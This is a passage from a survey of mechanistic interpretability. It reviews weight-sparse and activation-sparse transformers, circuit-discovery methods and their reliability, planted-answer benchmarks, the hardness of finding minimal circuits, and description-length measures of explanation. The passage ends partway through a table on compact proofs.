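In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a simpler constraint, training language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A transformer is a network with the alternating attention and MLP layers described earlier. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

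With so few connections, each unit can read from or write to only a few places in the residual stream, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many units.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed limit, replacing each deleted part's activation with its average. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between its remaining parts. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

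Across models, they found a tradeoff between capability and circuit size. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The larger model has more possible connections, and each unit has fewer nonzero ones. Its description is also only slightly longer. If a model has a million nonzero weights, raising the total from 100 million to a billion adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight to record its position.

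The clearest circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, such as units and attention channels, and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the quoted text, where that second signal determines the closing mark. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. Only some of its nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

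A second circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Suppose each opening bracket adds 1 to the signal. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat. The complete sparse model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure in the whole model is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

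### Small circuits and single weights under test

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the advantage was less consistent on a third. Drori then searched for a circuit that performed an absurd task, predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. A circuit for choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10 nodes.

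The search could also find the wrong rule for a real task. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. But if the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs met the error target. Many of those circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81.

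Drori attributes the problem to the circuit search rather than to sparse training. His version also set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Still, the 16-fold advantage depends on a similar search, and researchers don't yet know how much of that advantage would remain if each circuit had to keep working under the adversarial ablations that VPD uses.

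Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test one weight at a time, so they don't have to choose a task. They set an MLP weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should recover at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else should recover at most 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of all positions and work reliably on ten new pieces of text.

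| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a standard dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse models score much better than dense ones, but most of their weights still fail the test. Testing single weights also puts dense models at a disadvantage, because each weight in a dense model usually has very little effect. A dense model could therefore score badly and still have readable units or parameter components.

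### Sparse activity and separate tasks

Researchers can also limit the number of active units instead of the number of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 units, but only the 8 with the largest activations can affect the output for any one token.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of 11 units for this prediction. Some first-layer units respond to "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent the character and his hunger, and units in the last three layers promote verbs and finally "eat". The model keeps 95% of the original probability when all other MLP units are set to zero, and 20% when only these 11 are. Strongly reversing the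 hunger unit made "eat" and "ate" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

They repeated the search on 15 more prompts and reached the 95% level with at most 50 units on 14 of them. The median circuit had 12 units. These searches zero everything outside the circuit at once, so they could have some of the faults that Drori found. The test of the hunger unit gives more direct support, but only for one part of one circuit.

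The sparse model's units were also easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each unit and used it to tell texts that activated the unit from texts that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same prediction error (guessing would score 50%). The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP units to reach that error, but a dense model with as many units as the sparse one scored only 66.7%, so the extra units don't explain most of the gain.

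Because the model's active units are known, it can be used to test methods that look for hidden parts. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one layer and gave it the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. Its learned output directions had an average similarity of 0.71 to those of the real units, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. They also trained a smaller dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense unit mixed about 150 sparse units. Both results support the idea that parts can be much harder to recover after training than to keep separate during it.

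In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) looked for parts larger than a single unit in a network with three layers of 300 units. The network learned to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two numbers, a and b, with separate outputs for each calculation. Training penalized the absolute size of every weight.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian measured how much each weight mattered for each task, then kept the top quarter for one task and deleted the rest. When the network had been trained without a penalty, the remaining weights could only partly perform the chosen task. With a strong enough penalty, far fewer weights mattered, yet they performed that task almost as well as the full network and performed the other tasks worse. The researchers also connected such parts in a new way to rebuild a composite calculation the network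 had learned, without retraining.

Penalising the squares of the weights worked much less well. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to zero lowers a penalty on absolute values by 0.01, but a squared penalty by only 0.0001. The squared penalty therefore does little to remove small connections, and many of them remain.

Most of the specialisation appeared in the last hidden layers. The deepest set of hidden weights scored 0.88 with a strong penalty and 0.28 without one, on a measure that rises when important weights each serve fewer tasks. The first set changed much less. The separate outputs probably helped the later layers specialise. Csordás and colleagues had already found that sharing depends heavily on where information enters and leaves a network. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a penalty can strengthen modules, but not that it would create them for skills that share a single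 output, as they do in a language model.

### Learning the wiring and checking it against a known answer

Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, return to the idea of giving units positions, but let training move them. Each unit has a position in three dimensions and connects only to units in the next layer that lie within a radius R. If W is the learned weight and d is the distance, the effective weight is

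W × σ(R² − d²) when d < R, and 0 otherwise,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With their usual setting of R² = 1.5, two units at the same position keep about 82% of the weight, and two just inside the radius keep about half. If a stronger connection would reduce the prediction error, training pulls the two units together. If a weaker one would, it pushes them apart, possibly until the connection disappears. The method has no separate charge for wiring.

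Zhou and colleagues tested it on functions they had built from smaller ones, so they knew which steps depended on which. After training, they grouped nearby units into modules and linked two modules if more than half of the possible connections between them were active. They then matched the modules to the intermediate steps and compared the links between modules with the dependencies between steps.

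Precision is the share of extracted links that are correct, and recall is the share of correct links that the method found. If the true calculation has 10 links and the extracted graph has 6, of which 5 are correct, precision is 5/6 and recall is 1/2. The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives about 0.63 in this example.

Averaged over four kinds of function, the trained networks scored more than three times as high as untrained or randomised ones. For links that start from an intermediate step, the average F1 was 0.473. Precision was higher than recall throughout, so the graph missed correct links more often than it added false ones. A score below 1 doesn't always indicate an error, since different sequences of steps can compute the same function. The matching also used the known steps, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar network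 wouldn't have.

The learned wiring also improved predictions. Across 32 randomly built functions, a measure of error over different amounts of training data was 27% lower than for dense networks. The learned wiring also beat brain-inspired modular training on these functions. Dense networks did better when the answer depended on many inputs interacting in a single step. Wiring constraints may therefore help when a task has separable steps and hurt when it doesn't, and a researcher can't assume that every task has a good modular solution. Zhou and colleagues have not yet applied the method to transformers.

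### The cost, and the networks already in use

For language models, the main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. They could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists this limit as a challenge. The most capable models are far larger, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match their ability.

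Immature methods may account for part of the computation that sparse models need to train. Many units in these models never become active, and the training procedure still calculates updates for weights that it then sets to zero. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that, with limited training data and a well-chosen level of sparsity, sparse language models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times less training computation. However, that result doesn't show that such models have small or readable circuits.

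Even a sparse model that needed less compute would not explain how the dense models already in use work. Gao and colleagues propose training a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for circuits that dense models might share. The mistake on long lists is encouraging because it appeared in both kinds of model. But two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so each shared circuit would need its own test in the dense model.

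Another reply is to make an existing model sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most of a model's attention links while preserving its original prediction error, so fewer components take part in each behaviour. The resulting model is much closer to the models people use, but its MLP layers remain dense, and the explanation describes the altered model, which may reach the same answers in a different way from the original.

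Gao and colleagues have also tried to link a sparse model to a dense one. They train the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. When a run switches from one model to the other partway through, its predictions have to be nearly the same as those of the dense model alone. A researcher can then change something readable in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one.

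In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated that change into the four-layer dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second change, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. They chose both signals by hand.

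One suggestion for the largest models is to reduce the computing needed by building a linked sparse model for only a narrow set of situations, such as those involving deception. Like a transcoder, the linked model would still be a substitute for the dense model, so it could also learn shortcuts that the dense model doesn't use.

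## Whether a discovered module is the one the network uses

The five views differ on what a network's parts are and on what would show that the network uses them. There are four tests for this, and a candidate module can pass some and fail others.

- A part is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else.
- A part is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate only that part.
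- An explanation is predictive if researchers can use it to work out the effects of interventions that played no role in finding it.
- An explanation matches a planted answer if it agrees with a mechanism that somebody deliberately built into the network.

Most circuit searches aim for sufficiency. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that many published circuits fail strict tests that require both sufficiency and necessity.

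### A network with two paths

An invented network shows how the tests come apart. Its input x is 0 or 1, and its output should equal x. Two paths, A and B, each carry a copy of x, and the output is

y = min(1, a + b),

where a and b are the signals on the two paths. When x is 1, either path alone gives an output of 1. Path A is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and so is path B. A complexity penalty will drop one of them because the other is enough, but nothing in the score determines which one.

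Now suppose that B is only a backup. Its signal is ReLU(x − a), so it stays at zero unless something goes wrong with A. Language models contain something similar. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that when they ablated important attention heads, other heads contributed more to compensate.

| Intervention, with x = 1 | Output if B is a parallel path | Output if B is a backup |
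|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its normal value | 1 | 0 |

Unlike removing paths alone, the last intervention can distinguish the two networks, because it prevents B from reacting to the loss of A. A researcher who believes that B is a backup should predict an output of 0 before trying it, and one who believes that the paths work in parallel should predict 1. In the backup network, A produces the whole output in normal use, even though A isn't necessary for it.

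VPD's adversarial masks would not show which part the network uses either. If A counts as important and B doesn't, the output stays at 1 however much of B the adversary removes. The same is true if A and B are swapped, so at least two different answers pass. The masks test sufficiency much more strictly, but that doesn't help distinguish between two parts that are both sufficient.

### Many valid explanations of one small network

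Each real network could in principle have only one good explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The team then looked for explanations both by finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

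Both methods produced many valid explanations. The same network could have several circuits that made no errors, the same circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal steps. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

The last kind of ambiguity is the most troubling, because matching an explanation's steps to the network's internal steps was supposed to rule out explanations that only get the outputs right. For example, a network could check whether exactly one of two inputs is true by checking that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check whether the first is true but not the second, or the second but not the first. A network with spare units may contain signals that fit both descriptions.

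This result is a problem for all five views, since researchers who hold any of them could stop at the first explanation that passes. It is least damaging to the view that single units are the right parts, because the list of units is the same for everyone. But researchers who favour units still have to choose which ones belong to a circuit, and that choice is still ambiguous.

### Different circuits for the same computation

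Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models by asking whether models copy rare and common words in different ways. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the model should predict the sixth word next. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition with words sampled at their natural frequencies. In each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit three times per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

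The search method ACDC starts with all the connections between attention heads and MLP layers and tests them one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions barely change. In a network where either of two paths is enough to produce the prediction, ACDC would delete whichever path it tested first and keep the other.

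The circuits did well on sufficiency and necessity. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to less than half a percent in all 75 cases.

Yet the searches kept finding different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three searches for the same band. Two circuits for the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two circuits for different bands. That gap is small but statistically reliable, so a researcher who only compared the circuit diagrams might conclude that the model has components specialized for rare words.

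To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, whereas the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. They also transferred the model's internal activity at the end of a prompt from one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Both results suggest that the models copy all words in much the same way.

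A method that could never detect a difference would give the same result, so they also tested theirs on a task with two separate rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer memorised in training. Seven of the ten small transformers trained on this task learned both rules. In six of the seven, ablating attention heads impaired only copying, and ablating MLP layers impaired only the memorised answers. The search found clearly different circuits for the two rules in all six. These circuits overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

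The control experiment supports the general idea of functional modules, because the two rules depended on separate groups of parts. The copying experiment weakens the case for treating any single circuit diagram as a map of the network's own modules. However, the circuits in that experiment had whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and nobody yet knows whether circuits made of learned features vary as much.

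Even sufficiency depends on how researchers measure it. ACDC selects individual connections, but many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each part in it. For the connections common to all conditions in the largest model, this looser test raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted signals, as the leaked averages in *FlyHack* showed. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of search methods.

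### Why repeated searches disagree

Some of the variation comes from the search methods. ACDC is slow because it tests connections one at a time. EAP-IG is faster because it estimates the importance of all connections from gradients. It changes the input in small steps from a corrupted prompt to the real one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in a connection's activation.

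Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a flaw in this calculation. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays the same in the second, where the gradient is 10. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 6, by the total change, 1, and gives a score of 6. But the gradient of 10 shouldn't count, because the activation didn't change in that step. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient by the change in each step separately and adds the results, which gives a score of 2.

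Researchers comparing CEAP with EAP-IG drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit in each. CEAP's circuits agreed with each other at least as well as EAP-IG's, and often better. The variation between samples is therefore a fault that better methods can reduce.

Another part comes from how researchers score circuits on single prompts. They usually divide the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit is off by only 0.20, but the ratio is 21 when it should be 1. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extremely bad scores came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero.

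Rephrasing a prompt causes a more serious kind of variation in the circuits found. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible phrasings is unlimited.

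The copying experiment shows that low overlap isn't enough to support that conclusion, although the overlap here was much lower. Wu and colleagues also report more direct evidence from one failed intervention. They used one sentence to find a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs, then used that circuit to try to change the model's behaviour on another sentence, but the model became more likely to choose a singular verb.

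Sparse training doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu and colleagues examined Gao and colleagues' sparse models on two programming tasks and found that the models still used different circuits for different templates. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, by a similar amount on the task of closing quotation marks. The sparser models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything. This makes it less likely that training with a complexity penalty will by itself produce one module per job, though it doesn't contradict the finding that circuits in sparse models are smaller.

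### Whether a circuit carries over

A transfer test can show whether two phrasings of a task use the same mechanism, which comparing diagrams can't. Researchers find a circuit on one phrasing and check whether it still works on the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on a larger scale, with models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

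They first showed that a circuit can pass a test of sufficiency while combining two unrelated mechanisms. The two tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. An entity binding prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then stop just before naming what box D holds. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B using addition prompts, entity binding prompts or an equal mixture, and kept the top 5% of connections. In the table, 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with no connections kept.

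| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

On each task, the mixed circuit scores at least as well as the circuit specialised for that task. Only 28% of its connections appear in both specialised circuits, with 15% shared only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the entity binding circuit. A researcher who didn't know the prompts were mixed would have had no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

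Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content, for example by listing more people or using the passive voice. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models and counted a failure only if the loss was larger than random variation would explain.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
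|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total for all tasks is weak evidence about the other tasks. The last row is consistent with Bayat Makou and colleagues' result, since their copying task also used a repeated sequence. Some tasks may therefore have one mechanism that works for every variant, while others have several.

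Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret, because one circuit might contain the other or the two mechanisms might partly overlap. In the Qwen model, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

Overlap was again a poor predictor of transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

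These results count against looking for modules by naming a task and finding its circuit. The objection applies to much of the work on learned features and to the masks that Csordás and colleagues trained for chosen tasks. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then looking for each group's circuit. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by checking where each circuit works.

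### Networks with planted answers

Nobody knows the correct circuits in ordinary language models, so researchers can't check a discovered circuit against them. InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits, allows that comparison. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called CircuitLasso on 16 of InterpBench's synthetic cases and a more realistic one.

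CircuitLasso doesn't ablate anything. It records the activity of every part on many prompts, then tries to predict each part's activity as a weighted sum of the activity of earlier parts. It chooses the weights to minimise

squared prediction error + λ × sum of the absolute weights.

CircuitLasso's penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and the remaining weights are the circuit's connections. Sparse autoencoders apply the same kind of complexity penalty to features instead of connections.

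The table gives averages per case for the 16 synthetic networks, whose true circuits average 3.3 connections. The times also include the realistic case. EAP is a simpler version of EAP-IG. The last row shows the score for a method that always returned an empty circuit.

| Method | True connections missed | False connections added | Total errors | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.2 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 33.7 |
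| EAP-IG | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Empty circuit | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. As expected from its penalty, it reports fewer false connections than EAP-IG but misses slightly more true ones. But CircuitLasso, EAP-IG and EAP all miss about half or more of the true connections, and EAP makes almost as many errors as an empty circuit would. The true circuits had only three or four connections, planted in a small transformer, so researchers should be cautious about circuits with thousands of connections in a large one.

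Recorded activity also can't resolve the two-path problem. In the parallel version of the invented network, a and b are always equal, so y = a, y = b and y = ½a + ½b all predict the output perfectly. The absolute weights add up to 1 in each case, so the penalty is also the same. When Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to learned features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. They call the link spurious and attribute it to the two often occurring together in the training sentences.

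The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also compares search methods on a fixed set of tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average there. On their own copying task, however, ACDC's circuits recovered about 80% or more of accuracy in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. A method's rank on a fixed set of tasks may therefore poorly predict its performance on a new one.

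### Why nobody can be sure of the smallest circuit

Trying every possible circuit would at least show which is smallest, but there are too many to try. The largest model in the copying study has 80,581 connections between its heads and layers, so the number of possible circuits has more than 24,000 digits.

A cleverer search can't always avoid this difficulty. For example, a network might output 1 only if its input passes every check on a list. Each hidden unit can confirm certain checks, and every check needs at least one unit to confirm it. Finding the fewest units that preserve the output is then the same as set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Set cover is NP-hard, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

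Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many versions of the problem for MLPs, including finding circuits that work for one input and circuits that work for all inputs. They proved that many versions are intractable, even with several kinds of approximation. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already proved that a related task is computationally hard and impossible to approximate efficiently, even if researchers removed all other obstacles.

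These results are about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest questions can be answered efficiently. For example, researchers can find a circuit from which no single part can be removed by deleting parts one at a time until any further deletion would break the behaviour. This takes at most about n²/2 tests for n parts.

Such a circuit may still be far from the smallest. Suppose unit P confirms three checks, while R, S and T confirm one each. If the search deletes P first, it can't delete any of the others, and it stops with three units when one would have been enough. Mahdavi and colleagues' three interneurons meet the modest standard, because deleting any one of them abolished the walking rhythm, but some other set of one or two might also work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated searches with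 provable guarantees, which would be more reliable than a good score on a sample of prompts.

If a module is defined as the shortest explanation of a behaviour, it is hard to find. A researcher can show that one explanation is better than another, but usually can't show that it is on the accuracy-complexity frontier. Training a network to have few connections leaves less to search through, but Gao and colleagues still had to search for circuits in their sparse models.

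### An experiment that could decide between the views

So far, researchers have mostly tested each view on different networks with different measures. A fairer comparison would start with networks that contain known mechanisms, including parallel paths, backups and features that share units. Some mechanisms should work for every phrasing of a task and others for only one. Supporters of each view would receive the networks without being told the mechanisms, then run their methods from several random starts, with the same limit on explanation length.

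Each side would then predict the results of the same interventions before anyone ran them. The interventions would have to change the original network, for example by removing path A while holding B at its normal value. If each side chose interventions on its own features or components, the results wouldn't be comparable.

If descriptions of single units predicted the effects of the interventions as well as the alternatives did, learned features and weight components would be unnecessary. If groups of units predicted them equally well with shorter explanations, groups would be the better parts to use. If learned features or weight components did better only when features shared units, that would show that superposition is the reason to use them. The view that modules must be trained in would gain the most support if every method failed on ordinary networks but succeeded on networks trained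 with a complexity penalty.

The planted mechanisms could bias the result, since a mechanism built from single units would favour researchers who look for single units. The experiment would therefore need several kinds of mechanism, built by people with different views. It would also need a second round on an ordinary language model, which has no planted answer but can still be used to test predictions about interventions.

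## Which complexity to penalise, and whether a short explanation is readable

An experiment that holds every side to the same explanation length needs an agreed way to measure length, but researchers count at least six different things.

| What they count | Where they count it | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parts active on one input | Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, VPD | The size of the full list of parts |
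| All the parts | Lists of a model's units | How complicated each part is |
| Connections | Circuits in weight-sparse models | What each connection does |
| Bits of weights | Two-part codes for a layer | What the activation functions do |
| Steps in a proof or program | Compact proofs | Whether a person can follow the steps |
| A reader's effort | Tests with people or language models | How a different reader would manage |

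These counts can give very different results. The VPD team's lookup table, which has a separate component for every training text, does as well as possible on the first count and very badly on the second.

### One classifier, two rankings

Gauderis and colleagues work through a less extreme case, a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They draw it as boxes joined by wires, where each box is a table of weights. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire.

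The simplest diagram has one box with 4 × 64 = 256 weights, one wire in and one wire out. Describing it takes 3 × 16 + 256 × 8 = 2,096 bits. The preferred diagram has separate routes for animals and colours. One box condenses the first 32 features into four numbers, another turns those four numbers into animal scores, and a third computes the colour scores from the other 32 features. In a tangled version, the colour box also takes the four numbers on the animal route as input.

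| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Tangled routes | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate routes | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The undivided box has 3 parts and the separate routes have 9, so counting parts favours the undivided box. Counting bits favours the separate routes, unless each box or wire adds more than about 75 bits to the description.

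Even under the original scoring, the diagram can be shortened from 1,744 bits to 1,136. The classifier is linear, so the two boxes on the animal route can be multiplied together into one box with 64 weights. But if the network computes the four intermediate numbers, the shorter diagram omits a step that a faithful explanation should include.

### Short weights and short computations

VPD looks for a short description of the weights that a network uses on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls this "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation, which is what the researchers want. VPD also uses two proxies for simplicity: it restricts each subcomponent to one direction in and one direction out, and it penalises subcomponents that the model needs often. The researchers have no reason to think that either is the best choice, and they have no general measure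 of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

Suppose a single unit computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit checks whether both are on. Without the −1, the output would be 0, 1 or 2, and the unit would count how many inputs are on. The two weights are the same in each case, so if each weight belonged to a different subcomponent, a reader who studied the subcomponents separately couldn't tell whether the unit checks or counts.

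The VPD team's diagrams record how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. A preliminary study of how subcomponents combine inside MLP units suggests that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case, though the team calls this far from definitive.

They also suggest a way to avoid fixing a single trade-off between accuracy and length. The method could learn how heavily length must count before each subcomponent should be dropped, instead of labelling the subcomponent as needed or not. One decomposition would then give a rough description when length counts heavily and a nearly complete one when it counts little.

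### Adding the cost of interpretation

Bits of weights measure how much there is to read, but not how hard it is to make sense of. Gauderis and colleagues therefore define a compositional description length with three terms:

total = wiring + components + interpretation.

The wiring is the diagram, the components are the contents of its boxes, and the interpretation is the description needed to connect those contents to concepts the reader already has. Dividing a box into smaller ones usually lengthens the wiring and shortens the components. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total length of the three parts is at least that of the shortest way to write the resulting explanation, so reducing the total lowers an upper limit on that shortest length.

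By their test, a new division is worth making if it saves at least as many bits on wiring and components as it adds to interpretation. Going from the undivided box to separate routes saves 352 bits, so the change is worth making unless the new parts are more than 352 bits harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating animals from colours doesn't make them harder to interpret, which is plausible here. For a real network, somebody would have to measure the difficulty of interpretation, which varies from reader to reader.

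One argument connecting compression with readability uses a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to this conjecture, people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system that contains implicit explanatory knowledge, provided this knowledge falls within some class of complexity. The intuition is that a network succeeds by exploiting regularities in the world, and people understand the world through the same regularities. This condition on complexity could exclude the systems people most want to understand, if those systems have learned regularities too complex for anyone to grasp.

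Gauderis and colleagues propose building the conjecture into the code by giving short codes to the kinds of structure that people find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If code length ranks structures in exactly the order of how easy they are to interpret, every compression is guaranteed to give a better explanation. The guarantee is sound, but it assumes the link between shortness and readability that a sceptic would question. They acknowledge this and note that their own 8-bit and 16-bit code lengths don't satisfy the condition.

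The wiring may also become unmanageable as the boxes shrink. Gauderis and colleagues address this with a theorem showing that functions a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from small pieces, each with only a few inputs, and that the number of pieces grows polynomially with the size of the problem. This rules out exponential growth, but a polynomial number of pieces can still be too many for anyone to read.

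### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation lets the proof skip cases and so be short, and the accuracy it guarantees should be close to the true one.

In one study, 151 small transformers learned to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and the head copies whatever it attends to.

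Each proof combines a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights with a mathematical argument that the model's true accuracy is never below that minimum. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations its program performs. The last column of the table shows how many numbers someone who accepts the explanation behind the proof would still need to look up to describe the model's behaviour.

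| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
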